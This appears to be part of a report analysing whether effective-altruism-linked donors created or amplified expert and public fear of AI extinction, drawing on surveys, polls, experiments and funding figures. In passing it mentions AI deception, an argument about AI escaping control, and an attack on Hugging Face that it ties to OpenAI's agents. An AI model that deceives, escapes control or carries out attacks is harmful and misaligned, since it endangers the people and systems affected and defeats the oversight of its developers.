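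The lowest estimates come from surveys by EA-funded groups, which makes it unlikely that donors wanted only frightening numbers. In 2019, researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which EA donors support, found a median estimate of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, another grantee, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

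All of the figures are subjective estimates. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times apart, depending on how the question was asked. The surveys show that concern is common among AI researchers and that most of those concerned are not grantees. The donors influence what the researchers are asked. Without their money, there would probably be no widely quoted percentage for extinction, and newspapers might quote the researchers' views on deepfakes instead.

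### Forums, forecasts and prizes

If we look at experts one at a time, we can miss how a community forms their opinions. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues study four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

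They begin with an imaginary student who wants to use computer science for good. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and follows their career advice into a technology company, where she builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers from the forums. Her friends, her reading and her idea of a worthwhile career all come from the same community, and donors have paid for much of it, though nobody bribes her. A forecast that powerful AI is near can also make safety research seem urgent, which attracts grants and prizes, and these attract people who go on to make the next forecasts. The summary of a later interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, calls this a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

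This argument is better than the charge of conspiracy because it doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. People inside the field accept some of it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, says that researchers who built their own institutions outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths.

Universities are not a neutral standard either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue of *First Monday* that included Ahmed's paper, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish (reported in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they're right, a field without EA money would have had other funders with different blind spots.

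The obvious reply to Ahmed is that money can enlarge a field without determining its conclusions. Charities have greatly expanded cancer research, for example, but their funding is no reason to doubt that cancer is real. One of her four examples, prizes, gives this reply some support. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI soon, and the other to a critic of a well-known argument that AI will suddenly escape control. A second-prize essay put the chance of one feared kind of AI deception below 1%.

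Ahmed could fairly answer that the winners disagreed with the funder while still addressing the funder's own questions. They argued about timelines and probabilities of catastrophe, and an essay saying that these are the wrong things to study would have had little chance of winning. Researchers also can't examine an extinction that hasn't happened the way oncologists can examine a tumour, and when the evidence is this thin, a community's habits of thought can affect its conclusions more.

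Better evidence could distinguish between the two accounts. Fellowship programmes know which applicants they narrowly accepted or rejected. The two groups would have started with similar views, so if the accepted applicants were much more worried five years later, the programme probably changed their minds. If both groups were equally worried, the programme only gave jobs to people who would have been worried anyway. The FTX collapse offers another test, since dozens of grantees lost their funding within weeks for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If money sustained their worry, it should have faded more among those who left the field than among those who found new donors. Coefficient Giving could also ask new grantees for their estimates of the risk before the first payment and again some years later, and publish both sets.

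## Has the money made the public more worried about AI?

Donors could have created public worry about AI, made an existing worry more important to people, or supplied the words people use for it. Critics who call the concern manufactured are mostly claiming that donors created it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but many said so before the donors had spent much, and until September 2026 very few counted AI among the issues they cared about most.

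### When did concern rise?

The most useful series of answers is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew, which gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, has repeatedly asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

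| Year | More concerned than excited | EA-linked giving to AI safety | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | No comparable total | |
| 2022 | 38% | About $117 million (four funds) | ChatGPT's release on 30 November |
| 2023 | 52% | No comparable total | GPT-4 and the two open letters, all before that year's survey |
| 2024 | 51% | $168 million (Coefficient Giving only) | |
| 2025 | 50% | $351 million (Coefficient Giving only) | News stories about chatbots and suicide, after the survey |
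| 2026 | 52% | Over $1 billion (Coefficient Giving's forecast) | Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay, all after the survey |

Almost all of the rise came in a single 14-point jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had just come out, and GPT-4 and the two open letters followed in the spring. Pew didn't ask the question in between, so we can't use its figures to separate people's reaction to the products from their reaction to the letters. This period best supports the critics' argument, because Open Philanthropy had begun to fund the Center for AI Safety only months before the center released its statement.

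Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Americans worried about AI changed by no more than two percentage points.

Between 2023 and 2026 the worried share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. These changes count against the reply critics could make, that the campaign had already reached everyone it could frighten. The rise among young adults is better evidence for the critics, because campaigners started paying YouTubers in 2025 and YouTubers tend to have young audiences. However, half of the rise since 2024 had already happened by June 2025, when that work had barely begun. The rise may also reflect concern about jobs, since many young adults are looking for their first job and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

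Pew's question is about daily life, so it could miss a growing fear of extinction. Monmouth University has asked about extinction directly. In 2015, the year Open Philanthropy started funding work on AI, 44% of Americans said they were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before either letter, 55% said so. Two polls eight years apart are weak evidence of a trend, and "somewhat worried" can describe a mild concern. But the polls do rule out the simplest version of the charge, that the donors created the worry, because more than two in five people already reported it when the giving began. Films such as *The Terminator* (1984) are a likelier source.

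Other poll series disagree on whether worry about AI is rising or falling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup report from 2024. That year, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. But in Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), respondents were asked to choose between AI's potential and its risks, and the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The risks listed in the question were job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so it can't measure fear of extinction.

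### The polls of September 2026

Politico's finding that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity was the most quoted number of the autumn, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the details. Public First, a London research firm (not the American political network of the same name), surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The survey began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and on the survey's second day President Trump called the danger a hoax. Even so, 61% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 72% of Kamala Harris's.

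Forlini took this result as a sign that anti-AI feeling had grown while the administration was attacking EA, but one poll can't show growth, and the obvious figures for comparison come from differently worded questions. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, begun in late May, in which only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. After Politico's poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Zvi reproduces another figure, 64%, from the Democratic pollster David Shor.

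| Poll and sponsor | When | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, which has had $1 million from Open Philanthropy | 29 May–3 June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| David Shor, sponsor not stated | Autumn | It is at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% |
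| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | At least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

More people agree when the statement is easier to accept. Someone who puts the risk at one in twenty could reasonably reject the Argument's statement and accept the other three. The events of the summer may well have made the public more afraid, but nobody asked the same question before and after, so the size of the change is unknown.

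A sponsor's wording can also favor one answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition encourages agreement because it asks people to assume the safeguards are inadequate. But biased polling by campaigners doesn't explain the majorities in the table, since Quinnipiac and Politico, which have no obvious stake in the campaign, got the more alarming answers, and a magazine with money from Open Philanthropy published the least alarming one.

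### How much did people care?

In the Argument's survey, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out, and they made up a quarter of all voters. People who really expected to die would presumably rank AI higher, so many of these voters had probably hardly thought about their answer on extinction. If the donors were trying to frighten the public, they had had little success by then, despite spending well over $1 billion.

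People in other countries were similarly indifferent. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the marketing group behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This result is easier to believe because it was unwelcome to Seismic, which wants more public action on AI.

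According to Shor, AI's importance to voters then rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Zvi, who is very worried about AI, thinks its salience is rising fast but remains low.

EA-linked donors gave more than ever before in the year that Shor used for comparison, so a few public events apparently changed opinion as much in one week as record grants, new products and everything else did in a year. According to Axios, Coxon's post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" caused a much bigger stir once Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. No donor paid for the post's huge audience. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their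 own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. The belief in the executives' sincerity is a little surprising, given that 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but perhaps people find a warning more convincing when it comes from someone they don't trust to protect them.

Critics can still argue that funded groups drew more attention to the week's events than they would otherwise have received. This is plausible, since grantees had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and were among the first to repost Coxon, but no poll can test it. Even if the groups did amplify the events, the events themselves came from OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's staff.

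In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's events seem to have made the issue matter more to people who already disliked AI. If the events had simply made people more hostile to AI, this figure should have risen too.

### What are people afraid of?

The public's largest worry about AI is its effect on jobs. Extinction is not near the top in most polls that let people compare worries, though it ought to be if donors worried about extinction had created the public's concern. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a report on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, describes concern about jobs in both parties.

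People also worry about AI's effect on the environment, which has little to do with the extinction risk that concerns the donors. In a 2025 poll, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found 72% at least somewhat concerned. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were very or extremely concerned, up from about half the year before, and some 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% against building data centres in their own area and 21% in favour. Axios argues that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them heard that it might cause extinction. An NBC News poll from early March 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, supports this. It found that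 57% of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but that most want development slowed rather than halted, a milder position than some of the donors' grantees take.

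Many people are also hopeful and worried at once. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Yet 70% expected unintended harmful outcomes. A poll that includes only one of these statements will make the public seem much more hopeful, or more worried, than it is.

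All this supports Matthew Adelstein's reply to David Sacks, that most people's fears are not the ones the billionaires talk about. But the reply will become harder to defend, because campaigners who fear extinction now have a reason to spread worry about jobs. Trippenbach and his colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to move them to act, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest possible reasons, including people's reluctance to think about their own death and the difficulty of relating an AI takeover to their lives. They advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms, to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. Polls from before late 2025 are therefore a fairer test of the donors' influence than later ones, because a rise in worry about jobs no longer shows by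 itself that the donors didn't cause it. The donor-funded Tarbell fellows were already writing about chatbots and deepfakes in 2025, though.

### Are Americans unusually worried?

Sacks's evidence was a comparison of two countries. In China 83% of respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, and in the United States only 39% did, according to Roytburg. These numbers match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's AI Index made widely known the following year. The survey's other results don't support his argument. Canada was at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, though EA-linked donors spend far less in either country than in the United States. Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) were close to China. The share of Americans who saw more benefit than harm had also risen four percentage points since 2022, while the letters appeared and the donors' grants began to grow.

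The Chinese figure may not reflect public opinion accurately. Ipsos says its online samples in China and some other countries are more urban and better educated than the population, and heavy censorship in China may make people hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes.

Pew's international data fit the critics' view better, but only in part. Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026). The United States was at the top, with half of adults more concerned than excited, as one would expect if the donors' money had raised concern where they mainly spent it. But Italians were just as worried, and Australians, Brazilians and Greeks nearly as worried, although hardly any of the grants described above went to Italy,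 Brazil or Greece. South Koreans were the least worried, at 16%. They have a free press and use AI a great deal, so neither censorship nor unfamiliarity explains their low level of concern. Something else about these countries must matter, perhaps how people expect new technology to affect their jobs.

Politico also asked people in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain its question about AI destroying humanity. In each of the six countries, including the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts France, Britain and Canada close to the American level of nearly two-thirds. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and was 48% in the United States.

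Americans do hold the most extreme view more often. In the US, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries and about 11% across the other five. The donors' money could be one reason. Another could be that the companies, the resignations and the president's posts were all American news.

Comparing countries is difficult because campaigns cross borders. A French viewer can watch an American YouTube video, and French newspapers covered both letters. If donors' money had frightened the French as well, comparing France with the United States wouldn't show it. Sacks could argue that China is the right comparison because its censors keep most of that material out, but China also differs from the United States in its schools, economy, news and government, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of anyone's grants.

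### Do warnings about extinction work?

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees the message. The largest such study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

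Each participant read either five headlines with short opening texts or nothing. One group read about AI as a catastrophic danger, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

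The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects tested (they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance).

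So the mechanism that critics describe exists, and a steady supply of such headlines could plausibly make readers more worried. The experiment doesn't show how much more, because few people read five alarming headlines in a row and then immediately answer questions about them. The participants were also members of a paid online panel, balanced for ideology and gender but not representative of either country.

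People who saw no headlines thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the study to test the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes. They found little sign of this. The strongest evidence for the claim came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The result just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). A real effect should also have appeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, but the estimate there was an increase of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero.

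Some people who fear extinction have claimed more than this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the diversion claim "simply is not true", and its title suggests that one worry increases another. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, the effect was only 0.12 points and was no longer significant after correction. The data are good evidence that the worries don't compete in people's minds, but only weak evidence that they reinforce each other.

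They also don't measure the effect on governments. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An EU commissioner can be distracted even if voters aren't, and Nicolas Kayser-Bril's version of the claim was about this kind of effect.

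Hoes and Gilardi did not survey participants again weeks later, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. Research on elections suggests it may not last long. During a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily television adverts ran in different areas. The adverts strongly affected which candidate people preferred, but the effects soon faded.

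### How much worry could the money buy?

Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's fund put between $3 million and $71 million into public-facing work in 2025. Even if all of it had been spent on Americans, that would be between 1 and 26 cents for each of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Elon Musk spent about $1.65 per adult on the 2026 elections.

To estimate how much the spending could have changed opinion, we need to know how much an advert changes it. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and support for the candidate by about 0.7 percentage points. The extinction headlines changed ratings by roughly five times as much. That may be because people have firmer opinions about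 presidential candidates than about AI, or because participants in the headline study had just read five headlines on the subject they were asked about.

Suppose the donors had spent all their money on online video adverts at $20 per thousand views. Suppose also that each view affected worry about AI as much as seeing a campaign advert affects support for a candidate, and that the effect lasted two weeks.

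| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Public-facing spending in 2025 | $3 million | $71 million |
| Spending per US adult | 1 cent | 26 cents |
| Views bought in the year | 150 million | 3.6 billion |
| Views per adult in any two weeks | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Extra adults worried at any one time | 0.015 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |

If each view were five times as persuasive, to match the headline experiment, the high estimate would be 1.8 points.

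The estimates depend most on the assumption about fading. If the effect never faded, and the tenth view worked as well as the first, the high estimate would be about nine points in a year, a very large change in public opinion. Pew's figure rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is small enough to be chance, so the kind of worry Pew measures did not rise by anything close to nine points.

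The same method gives a rough estimate of what the money could have done before the 14-point jump in 2023. If 16% of the four main EA funds' $117 million in 2022 went to public-facing work, as in the high estimate for 2025, that was $19 million, enough for about 3.5 views per adult. Even if their effect didn't fade at all, those views would have made another 2.4% of adults worried. At least 11 of the 14 points would need another explanation, and the arrival of ChatGPT is an obvious one.

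Dividing the donors' budget by the number of adults accounts only for persuasion paid for by the view. It leaves out the free coverage that newspapers around the world give to open letters and grant-funded experts. If the donors did change public opinion on a large scale, they would have done it through this coverage.

### Whose words are these?

The donors' influence is easiest to see in the language of the debate. EA-linked donors have helped pay for AI Impacts' surveys. Hoes and Gilardi describe the surveys' 5% figure as "frequently cited" and note that people now call such estimates "p(doom)". Axios described the panic of September 2026 as the moment millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the odds of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Musk reached their own estimates without any grant, but donors had helped make it normal for researchers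 to have such an estimate.

Pollsters have also begun to ask about the campaigners' proposals. Politico offered respondents a pause in development, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in its letter, and 48% chose it. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow down. Few pollsters would have thought to ask such questions before 2023. Some respondents had probably never considered a pause before the poll, so these percentages partly measure how reasonable the idea sounds to people hearing it for the first time.

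The public took much longer to use such words without a pollster's prompting. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people hardly ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", even when the two letters were published or when governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about chatbots and suicide. For at least two years, the donors' vocabulary circulated mostly among researchers, journalists and officials. When Coxon's post reached everyone else, reporters had percentages to quote and experts who could explain them. That probably helped the story last, though nobody has measured how much.
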